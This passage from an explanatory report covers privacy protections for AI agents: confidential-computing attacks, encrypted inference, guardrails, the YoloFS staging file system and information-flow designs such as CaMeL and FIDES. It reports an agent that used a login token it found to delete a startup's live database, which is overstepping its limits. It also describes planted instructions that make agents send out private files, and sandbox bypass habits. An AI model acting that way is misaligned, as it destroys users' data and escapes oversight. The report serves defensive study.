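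Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system in 2025. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the service is meant to give cloud processing the same privacy as processing on the phone. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the architecture, the encrypted channels and the hardened AI chips, but not the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. The review is therefore useful evidence about the parts Google built, but it does not show whether the AMD platform provides the protections claimed for it.

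### How much slower is protected hardware?

The slowdown depends heavily on the software. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured 4% to 8% less output on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The loss shrank as the workload grew.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), three researchers at Mozilla, found a larger loss on the same type of GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They compared normal and protected modes with two models. In protected mode, total output fell by 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, and by 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. (They give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the lower figure.) Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token.

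Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown on the newer B200 to the way the main processor hands jobs to the GPU. The GPU calculates at full speed in protected mode, but each job takes about 12 millionths of a second longer to hand over because the hardware encrypts the handover. In a simulated model that sent 181 jobs at every step, protected mode was 2.4 times slower. When they bundled the jobs into one, it was only 4% slower. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds a further delay, which grows with the amount of traffic.

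Two researchers at Confidential.ai ran real models, one with 397 billion parameters, in trusted execution environments. With good settings the models were 1% to 3% slower, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software. The company presumably benefits from low figures, but the researchers ran each test twice on the same machine and changed only the protection, so the comparison is fair. Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid trusted execution environments, though doubts about the hardware are more serious.

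### TEE.fail and the chip makers' replies

In October 2025, a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that records encrypted data as it passes between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording device, which the team built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

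The attack exploits a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same value written to the same place always produces the same encrypted data, so an attacker can learn to recognise the encrypted forms of certain values. The team used this to work out the secret key behind an Intel processor's attestations. Anyone with that key can sign a false attestation for any program. Alice's device would find a valid signature and send her letter to an unprotected machine. The team also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor.

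Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers such physical attacks out of scope after this research. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD plans no mitigations. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA also acknowledged the problem. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

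The chip makers are consistent, since they had already excluded physical attacks. But many customers choose this hardware to avoid having to trust the operator, who has physical access to it. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only listed processors. Either way, Alice again has to trust the company that guards the building. Apple's ledger and second vendor should help, because a stolen Intel key alone would probably not be enough to impersonate a machine in the service.

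Whoever controls the host machine can carry out two later attacks using only software. In TDXRay, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed prompts from Intel's protected virtual machines without decrypting any memory. Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The operator can't read the table but can detect which parts of the memory the program uses, and the sequence reveals the words. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the reconstructed and original prompts. The lookup happens on the main processor, so protecting the GPU doesn't help.

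In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies that rely on protected hardware for private AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. They also built a tokenizer whose pattern of lookups is the same for every text, with a delay they consider acceptable. In *TDXRay*, AMD classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and leaves it to software developers to avoid lookup patterns that depend on the text. Apple says that it doesn't rely on protected hardware alone against such attacks. Its rules on inspection and access also cover the software that controls the host machine in PCC on Google Cloud.

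The other attack, Fabricked, is worse for AMD. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026 and that it worked every time. It gives a malicious cloud host full access to the memory of a supposedly protected virtual machine and can also forge attestations. Google's Private AI Compute uses the same AMD technology in the part NCC Group did not review. Whether the service was vulnerable would depend on its exact processors and Google's other protections.

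### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the server's hardware with the text, because the server never has the key. Alice's device turns the letter into numbers and encrypts them. If E(*a*) is the encrypted form of *a*, the server has two special operations, ⊕ and ⊗, such that

decrypt(E(*a*) ⊕ E(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

decrypt(E(*a*) ⊗ E(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

Given E(7) and E(5), the server can produce an encrypted 12 or an encrypted 35 without learning any of these numbers. Recent systems for language models mostly use CKKS, a scheme that gives approximate results and packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block.

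Most of the work in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, consists of multiplying and adding, so it suits this method. But a transformer also has non-linear steps. One of them, softmax, turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and it needs exponentials and division. CKKS can do neither directly, so programmers replace them with approximations built from additions and multiplications. A simple one for the exponential is

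eˣ ≈ 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6

At *x* = 1 this gives 2.67, close to the true 2.72, but at *x* = 5 it gives 39 instead of 148. Covering a wider range takes more terms, and therefore more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, note that a few unusually large values inside a model can widen the range for all the others, so they adjust the model beforehand to shrink those values.

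An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server must refresh it through a procedure called bootstrapping. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a system in which the limit is 13 in a row. Bootstrapping then takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication. In an ordinary model, multiplying large tables of numbers accounts for most of the computation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that in an encrypted model, the non-linear steps do instead.

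Progress has been quick. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds on one H100 to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, also for 128 private tokens. That is about 100 words, shorter than most tax letters, and these times cover only processing the prompt, not generating a reply.

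Generating text is slower because each new token depends on the previous one. Kanpak and Unat ran every step on the server with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. The server took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. At that rate, a 50-word summary would take about 11 hours. Alice's device could instead decrypt the result after each step, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. In their measurements, this saved the server only 2.2% of its time per token, and the device had to stay connected for 4.7 hours to get 16 tokens.

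Alice also has to trust the server to do the right calculation. These systems are designed for an operator that follows the rules but tries to learn what it can. A dishonest operator could run a different model and return a false summary, even though it can't read her letter. The operator also learns the length of the prompt.

### Splitting a number between two companies

Secure multi-party computation uses several machines, each with a share of the data that means nothing alone. Suppose Alice's letter contains the number 7. Her device picks 19 at random, sends it to one company and sends −12 to another, since 19 + (−12) = 7. To multiply the secret by 3, each company multiplies its own share. One gets 57 and the other −36. They send these to Alice, who adds them and gets 21. Neither company has learned the 7 or the 21. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed limit, like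 the hours on a clock, so that a share reveals nothing about the size of the secret.)

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. Let the second secret be 5, split into 8 and −3. The product is

(19 − 12) × (8 − 3) = 19×8 + 19×(−3) + (−12)×8 + (−12)×(−3) = 35

The first company can compute 19×8, and the second can compute (−12)×(−3). But each of the two middle terms needs one number from each company, and exchanging those numbers would reveal the secrets.

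A standard solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. The companies hold shares of *a* = 4, *b* = 2 and their product *c* = 8, and neither knows the full values. They exchange just enough to learn 7 − 4 = 3 and 5 − 2 = 3. Call these differences *d* and *e*. They reveal nothing about 7 and 5, because *a* and *b* are random and secret. The product is then

*c* + *d*×*b* + *e*×*a* + *d*×*e* = 8 + 6 + 12 + 9 = 35

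The companies can calculate shares of this sum separately, since both now know *d* and *e*. Each multiplication needs fresh random numbers and an exchange of messages. The companies can combine many exchanges into one, but the non-linear steps still require many rounds, so the computation slows down when the machines are far apart. *FuseFSS* (2026) estimates that BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, takes 3.4 seconds to process 128 tokens when two servers share a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance connection.

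Models that write text need much more data. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 cryptographic systems. One with three parties took 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes of traffic per token with a model of around 7 billion parameters. Another, with two parties, took 832 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes. A third took only 23 to 38 seconds, not counting the time to prepare 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys for each query.

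The systems can't be ranked by these times because only one of the 1,891 possible pairs shares the same assumptions about privacy, accuracy and costs. Since 2024, the largest model run with conventional protection has had 13 billion parameters. Larger models had weaker protection or used only part of the model for each token. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take from two minutes to several hours per token.

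If two companies hold the shares, Alice must trust the companies not to combine them. In some two-party systems, her own device is one of the parties. This removes the risk, but her device has to exchange gigabytes of data for every token.

### Running the model at home

A model on Alice's laptop needs no special encryption, because the letter never leaves the laptop. The main limit is memory. If software stores each parameter in four bits, a common compromise that costs some accuracy, a model with 8 billion parameters needs

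8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4 gigabytes

By the same calculation, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes of memory, and one with 397 billion takes up about 200. Memory also limits speed. A typical small model uses all its parameters for every token, so a laptop that can read 100 gigabytes a second from memory can write at most 25 tokens a second with the 4-gigabyte model.

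By this arithmetic, even the 13-billion-parameter model in the cryptographic tests would need only 6.5 gigabytes, so a good laptop could run any of the models in those tests much faster than the cryptographic methods can. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation therefore offer Alice little at present if she wants a private summary of a tax letter. They make more sense if the company wants to keep its model secret, or if her device is very weak.

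Local models compare less well with the large models in data centres. Apple has strong reasons to do as much as it can on the devices it sells, but it sends its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use by agents, to PCC on Google Cloud. Alice may therefore be able to run a simple summary on her laptop but not a large reorganisation of her files. A local model also does not protect her from other programs on the laptop or from an employer that manages it.

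### Searching an index without reading it

Homomorphic encryption is a better match for searching by meaning than for writing. If all embeddings have the same length, cosine similarity ranks passages in the same order as this simpler score, where *q* is the embedding of Alice's question and *d* that of a passage:

*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

Comparing an encrypted question with an index of passages takes only multiplication and addition, with no long chain of steps. For an index of 10,000 passages, each represented by an embedding of 768 numbers, the server has to do 7.68 million multiplications. If each encrypted block holds 16,384 numbers, as in Kanpak and Unat's system, the server needs 469 block multiplications, plus the work of adding up the results. The calculation takes less computation if only the question is secret and the server may read the index. If the index contains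 private files, it must be encrypted too, because an attacker can turn embeddings back into text.

Finding the highest score is awkward because comparing numbers is another non-linear step, so the server can instead return all the encrypted scores for Alice's device to decrypt and sort. The server also has to score every passage, because skipping most of them, as an ordinary fast index does, would reveal which subjects she is asking about. When her device then requests passage 4,017, the request reveals which passage she wants. Hiding this requires another technique, private information retrieval, in which the server again processes the whole collection.

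A trusted execution environment can search a large index much faster, but the pattern of lookups could leak information, as it does with a tokenizer. Alice can avoid the problem by keeping an index of her own files on her laptop, as LSFS does, but a company with millions of documents can't give every employee a copy.

### A hidden instruction still works

All four approaches can keep Alice's letter from the operator, but none of them stops a model from following a planted instruction. Suppose a document she has downloaded contains an instruction to upload the letter to an attacker's address. In a trusted execution environment, the attestation can be genuine and the approved agent running, yet the model reads both documents, as Alice intended, and outputs a command to upload the letter. If the harness runs the command, the attacker gets the readable letter, even though the operator still can't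 see it.

With homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, the server would return the tool call encrypted or split into shares. Alice's device would recover it, and the harness would run it.

Keeping text from the operator can also make such an attack harder to notice, because the operator can't scan prompts or review logs it can't read. A trusted execution environment can run a scanner inside the protected area, and NCC Group's review of Google's service included "AI Safety Modules". With homomorphic encryption, the scanner would have to work on encrypted text, and only Alice's device could read the result.

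A local model can also send the letter out if its harness has a network connection. Alice can prevent this by cutting the agent off from the network, which works no matter who can read the prompt.

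## What can the file system enforce itself?

Cutting an agent off from the network keeps Alice's letter on her laptop, but the agent can still delete or garble it there. Harnesses guard against this with checks on what the agent may do, called guardrails. Zhong and colleagues compared the guardrails of six coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Cursor and Copilot). They argue that a harness usually has to decide whether to allow a command before anyone knows what it will do to the files. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files.

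### What the guardrails in a harness miss

A harness has the most control over its own tools for reading and writing files, because it carries out each call itself and receives the exact path. It can block access to Alice's finance folder or require her approval first. But programs that the agent starts from the shell don't use these tools, so the agent can often print a file that the harness blocked it from reading. This gap appears in 77 of the 290 reports of file misuse. Strict rules also block ordinary work. Gemini CLI denies access outside the project folder, and it completed only 55% of the test tasks that involved files elsewhere. Users who need those files have a reason to loosen the rules.

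Most harnesses therefore also compare shell commands with a list of patterns. Codex has 120 default rules and Copilot 122, and each set takes up thousands of lines of code. These filters check only the wording of a command. No list can cover every way to delete a file, and the same wording can have different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it removes only temporary files, while in another the build instructions make it delete the source code and its history too.

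Wu and colleagues also tested five approval systems that judge commands from their text, all of which use a language model for at least some decisions. They used 682 programming tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly would do harm. With these systems, between 14.8% and 18.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the commands.

A sandbox avoids the problem of wording because the operating system enforces its limits on every program inside. But it doesn't protect the files the agent is working on. It can keep an agent away from Alice's photos, but can't stop the agent from emptying the tax folder she asked it to tidy.

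Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. Codex and Cursor then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and some users turn the sandbox off after repeated offers. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, the sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to do.

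### Approval fatigue

A harness can also ask the user for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in released products show only the raw command on a single line. Previews of the change appear mostly for edits made with the harness's own tools. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex wrote commands of up to 330 characters for simple jobs. When it asked to replace one word in a file, choosing "don't ask again" would have approved every later edit made with the same program.

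Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object when they have something they can judge.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own files, so real users may be more careful, but the decline over a session is still consistent with approval fatigue.

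Smaller studies also suggest that people approve requests to get rid of them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss the request, and only three read requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A harness that learns from past approvals could therefore infer trust that users don't have. Many users skip the requests altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

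In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude Code sends the agent's actions to the classifier instead of asking the user, and the classifier blocks those it classifies as destructive or outside the task. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw.

Wu and colleagues found the classifier much less effective on 102 tasks in which the agent ran a harmless-looking tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with the classifier and 71.6% with no approval step. The two results are compatible because the danger in Anthropic's experiment was in the text of the command, while Wu and colleagues hid it in the program that the command started. They also used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier, so their figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

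### How YoloFS stages a change

YoloFS, presented in 2026 at SOSP, a leading operating systems conference, sits between the agent and the real file system. Files and folders look ordinary to the agent, but every access passes through YoloFS, whichever program makes it. YoloFS stages each change until the user commits it to the real files or aborts to discard it, and the agent cannot do either.

An obvious way to stage changes is to keep a second folder tree that holds the altered files. Union file systems, which show two or more folder trees as one, work like this. But they usually have to copy a whole file into the second tree just to record a new name, which is slow for a large video. Zhong and colleagues avoid the copying by storing a file's contents separately from its path. YoloFS has three parts:

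- The file store is a single folder that holds new and changed contents under numbers instead of names.
- The override tree maps a path to its current contents, which may be a numbered file in the store, a file or folder at some location in the real file system, or nothing if the agent has deleted it. Paths without an entry lead to the real file as usual.
- The journal is a running list of every change to that map.

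Suppose an agent tidies Alice's tax folder:

| What the agent does | New entries in the map | What is on the real disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects "expenses" | "expenses" leads to stored file 1 | The old version |
| Deletes "draft" | "draft" leads to nothing | The draft |
| Renames the folder "scans" to "scans 2025" | "scans 2025" leads to the real folder "scans", and "scans" leads to nothing | The folder under its old name |

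If the agent now lists the folder, it sees the corrected expenses and "scans 2025", but no draft. Before Alice decides, YoloFS replays the journal to work out the overall result, so the list of changes leaves out any file the agent created and then deleted. If she aborts, YoloFS clears the map, the store and the journal, and her folder is as it was. If she commits, it moves stored file 1 into place, deletes the draft and renames the folder.

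After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot by adding a marker to the journal. If a later command changes "expenses" again, YoloFS saves the result as a new stored file and keeps the earlier one. Each journal record includes what the path led to before the change, so YoloFS can list one command's effects by reading only the records between two markers. It shows this list to the agent.

If the agent finds a problem, it can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal and switches to it. It keeps the abandoned records so that the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what happened. Ordinary file operations use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

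### Why secret files need a rule in advance

Staging can't undo a read, because a program that has read a password may already have sent it to someone. So YoloFS also has access rules, which the user can add or change while the agent is working. Each path has one of five rules: allow everything, deny everything, allow only reading, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. A folder's rule covers everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own.

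When a program tries to access a file that requires the user's permission, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or refuse that one access, or set a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent can't answer its own requests or change the rules.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who asks an agent to build a program that has a malicious dependency. The build command looks routine, but it starts a script that tries to read the developer's secret key for logging in to servers and change a shell settings file.

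1. The script tries to open the key. The key is in the developer's home folder, where the default rule is to ask, so YoloFS pauses the script and shows the developer which file it wants.
2. The developer refuses. The script doesn't get the key and has nothing to send.
3. The script changes the settings file. YoloFS puts the altered version in its store, and the real settings file stays the same.
4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent the refused read and the changed settings.
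5. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries another dependency.
6. At the end of the session, the developer reviews the remaining changes and commits them.

The settings file is normally in the home folder too, so YoloFS would presumably ask the developer to approve that change as well. Approving it carelessly would matter less than carelessly approving the request for the key, because the developer could still discard the change at the end but couldn't undo the approval for the key.

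A path rule also can't control what happens after a permitted read. If Alice lets an agent open her tax letter to summarise it, the rule doesn't stop the agent from sending the text elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues deal only with files and leave network services to other protections.

### Tests of YoloFS

For their main safety test, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a tool for checking code that also deleted source files. They put the harmful code in a readable script, behind one or more layers of other scripts, or in a compiled program without its source code. They kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code to give the agents a good chance of noticing it.

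Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other one. Copilot had the same totals. Gemini CLI caused damage in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex asked in all 11 whether it could run the command outside its sandbox. Zhong and colleagues don't count this as success, because the question didn't reveal what the command would do.

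With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In one, it found that the code checker had deleted two files, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", and undid the deletions. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage as part of the task. One script copied a program's source code to a new location and deleted the original folder, which Claude treated as normal for a deployment.

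The real files were intact in all 11 tasks because the changes were still staged. In the three that Claude accepted, they would stay intact only if the user noticed the problem before committing. The test didn't include people, and approval fatigue could affect this final review too. In a separate performance test, one session ended with more than 100,000 changed files, too many for anyone to check one by one.

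A second test measured interruptions. It had 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, with these results:

| System | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task | Questions per task inside the project folder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
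| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS roughly halved the number of questions compared with Claude Code alone. Nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where YoloFS needs no permission because it can undo the changes. Outside the folder, the rate fell only from 1.1 questions per task to 0.9. Codex produced as few questions as YoloFS, but it writes directly to the real project files. A program answered every question with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so the test doesn't show whether people make better decisions when they see a path instead of a command.

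YoloFS was only slightly slower than an ordinary file system. It read and wrote a 1-gigabyte staged file at within 2% of the normal speed. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, it was as fast as an ordinary file system except for 3.5 extra seconds to commit the changes. These figures don't include the time YoloFS takes to copy a real file into its store when a program first opens it for writing, so the first edit to a very large file would be slow.

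YoloFS runs only on Linux and supports two kernel versions, so it couldn't have prevented the loss of 48,218 files on Windows in September 2026, although staging is designed for that kind of mistake.

### An outside test and a rival design

Wu and colleagues tested the part of YoloFS that the agent sees. They rebuilt its change summaries and undo commands and used them with GLM-5.3-Flash on the 102 tasks with hidden damage, which they had developed from the YoloFS tests. The damage remained at the end of 35.3% of the tasks, about half the rate without approval. It remained in only three of the 66 tasks where the agent undid changes at least once, compared with 33 of the 36 where it never did.

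This is similar to the original result, in which Claude missed the damage in three of 11 tasks, or 27%. The 35.3% figure is for staged changes that a user could still reject. Wu and colleagues didn't test that final review or the access rules, but their result shows that a user can't rely on the agent to catch everything before the review. Going back also often kept the agent from completing the task, and only 22.5% of tasks ended both complete and undamaged.

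On the 682 programming tasks, 21.2% ended in harm with the YoloFS interface and 19.7% without any approval, a difference too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues say YoloFS brought no improvement because nobody can take back a secret once an agent has sent it. Their breakdown by type of harm doesn't fit this explanation well, since leaks of information were slightly rarer with YoloFS, while destruction of files was more common, at 27.7% compared with 14.9%. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it is based on the commands an agent ran and so may count a deletion that the agent later undid.

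Wu and colleagues designed a rival system, Caper, which also runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects. Caper runs the command in an isolated container without network access and records the files the command changes, the secrets it reads and the connections it attempts. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, then keeps or reverses the effects before the agent sees any output.

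With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm, and 60.8% were completed without damage. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, while the same model blocked 61.8% of them when it judged commands without the report of their effects. A decision typically took about three seconds. The tests didn't include an attacker who knew about Caper, and a malicious program might act harmlessly while Caper is monitoring it and do its damage later.

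### What existing undo tools cover

Several older tools can also reverse an agent's changes, with different gaps:

| Tool | What it covers | Can it undo a single command? | Can the agent destroy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git | Files the user has chosen to track | Only if someone saved a version just before | Yes, the history is in an ordinary folder |
| Snapshots in the file systems ZFS and Btrfs | Whole disks or folders chosen in advance | Only with a snapshot just before, and going back may also undo other programs' changes | Only with enough privileges |
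| Union file system (OverlayFS) | Everything under the folders it combines | Only with a new layer for each command | Not the originals, if it can't reach them another way |
| YoloFS | All files the agent can reach on the machine | Yes, until the user commits | No, unless it finds a flaw in YoloFS |
| Backup on another machine | Whatever it copied last | No | Only if the agent can log in to it |

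ZFS and Btrfs also require the user to move existing files to a disk formatted for them. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, works with existing disks, but it slows down as layers accumulate and failed at about 50 snapshots in tests by Zhong and colleagues.

Harnesses also have their own undo functions, but these often miss changes made from the shell. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out this gap in Claude Code's file snapshots. They designed BranchFS, a file system that gives an agent several separate workspaces so that it can try different solutions at once. OpenDev, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has the same gap in its undo log, so it also keeps a hidden Git history of the project. The system in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) takes a snapshot before a risky command but restores it only if the command reports an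 error, so it would not undo a command that successfully deletes the wrong folder.

Other designs cover more than files. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores running programs together with the files they use, because restoring only the files can leave a program with information in memory that no longer matches the disk. *Chronos* (2026) gives an agent separate versions of files and databases, and leaves the original folder untouched.

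For office work, the harder problem is often seeing what changed. A list of altered files would show Alice that her expense records are different, but not that one amount is now wrong. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows changes by cell in a spreadsheet and by slide in a presentation. Agents scored higher on 57 file-editing tasks when they could see these changes before submitting their work. The tests didn't measure whether people catch more errors this way.

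### Backups beyond the agent's reach

None of these staging systems can help once the user has committed a bad change. The user then needs a copy the agent can't delete, such as the Dropbox versions that saved the law professor's lectures. A backup on the same disk, or one the agent can log in to, doesn't offer this protection.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that kept its data with the hosting company Railway. According to Railway, as reported in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was working on an unrelated problem and found a login token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, and Railway's software carried out the deletion immediately.

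According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the customer said the backups were on the same volume, or storage unit, as the live data, so one request deleted both. PocketOS began to rebuild its data by hand. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered everything. Railway has since changed its software so that users can undo this kind of volume deletion for 48 hours.

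YoloFS couldn't have reversed this deletion, because it happened on Railway's servers. A rule that denied access to the file containing the token could have prevented the deletion, if the user had known the file was there.

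## Can untrusted text be kept from directing the use of private files?

The access rules in YoloFS cover files, whereas information-flow control attaches rules to the text itself, so they still apply after an agent has read it. Software labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. It passes the labels on to anything made from that data and checks them before the agent acts. A planted instruction can still mislead the model, but the software can block the resulting action if the labels don't allow it.

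### A contract and a stranger's email

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarise a confidential contract together with an email from a stranger. The company's lawyers wrote the contract, and Alice and Ben may read it. Only Alice and the stranger may read the email.

| Text | Who may read it | Trusted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Alice, Ben | Yes |
| Email | Alice, the stranger | No |
| Summary of both | Alice | No |

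The last row follows from a rule that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use for mixed data. A person may read the mixture only if they may read every part of it:

{Alice, Ben} ∩ {Alice, the stranger} = {Alice}

The mixture is trusted only if every part is. The summary is therefore both secret and untrusted.

Before the assistant acts, the software applies two rules. Only trusted data may lead to an action with consequences, and everyone who receives a text must be on its list of readers. Emailing the summary to the stranger breaks both rules, so the software refuses, but it allows the assistant to show the summary to Alice because that breaks neither rule.

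With only the secrecy rule, the email could still make the assistant delete the contract. With only the trust rule, the assistant could send the contract to an outsider, provided nothing untrusted had led it to.

Under these labels, Ben can't have the summary either, because he isn't allowed to read the email. This applies even if the summary doesn't mention the email, since the software can't tell which parts of a prompt influenced the model's words.

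### CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything

In 2023, Willison proposed a design in which one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second, "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that the CaMeL researchers found in the 2023 design. If the quarantined model is asked to find an email address in a document, a planted sentence can make it return the attacker's address, and the first model then sends the file there.

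CaMeL adds labels to close this gap. Suppose Alice asks it to find her accountant's address in the accountant's last email and send her expense records there:

1. The planning model sees only Alice's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address, opens the records and sends them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
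3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a later version of the system, calls these tags sources and readers.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy compares the tags on the address and the records with the rules for sending email. If the address is unknown, CaMeL can block the message or ask Alice.

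The guarantee covers the choice of actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent to a plan that comes only from the user's request and other trusted information. Text in a file can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. Separate policies control what data goes into each step.

These defenses work only if the user's request was not written by an attacker. CaMeL would not have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because an employee pasted in the attacker's prompt as the request.

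The design can also protect privacy. Willison points out that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that runs the planning model would then receive Alice's request but not her files.

Critics have questioned how strong the guarantee is. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python is a poor basis for it, partly because errors can change which steps run. If a secret value causes an error, someone who sees the program stop can learn something about the secret. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, notes that most such systems tolerate a leak of at least one bit per run and often deliberately relax their guarantees to stay usable. A buyer should therefore ask where a product relaxes its guarantees.

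### FIDES decides one step at a time

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, as an ordinary agent does. If the model read a stranger's email directly, its whole prompt would become untrusted and the rules would block most later actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

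Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their untrusted text in a variable.
2. The planner has an isolated model without tools check for a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
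4. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and names into a fixed form, which stays in a variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, and a policy engine checks the labels before the tool runs.

The answer in step 3 is technically untrusted too, so the policy has to make an exception for it, on the grounds that a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

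FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret text can't flow directly to somewhere an outsider can see. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer may infer from which tools the agent uses and in what order, or leaks through timing and packet sizes. Like CaMeL, FIDES assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### How much work do the agents still complete?

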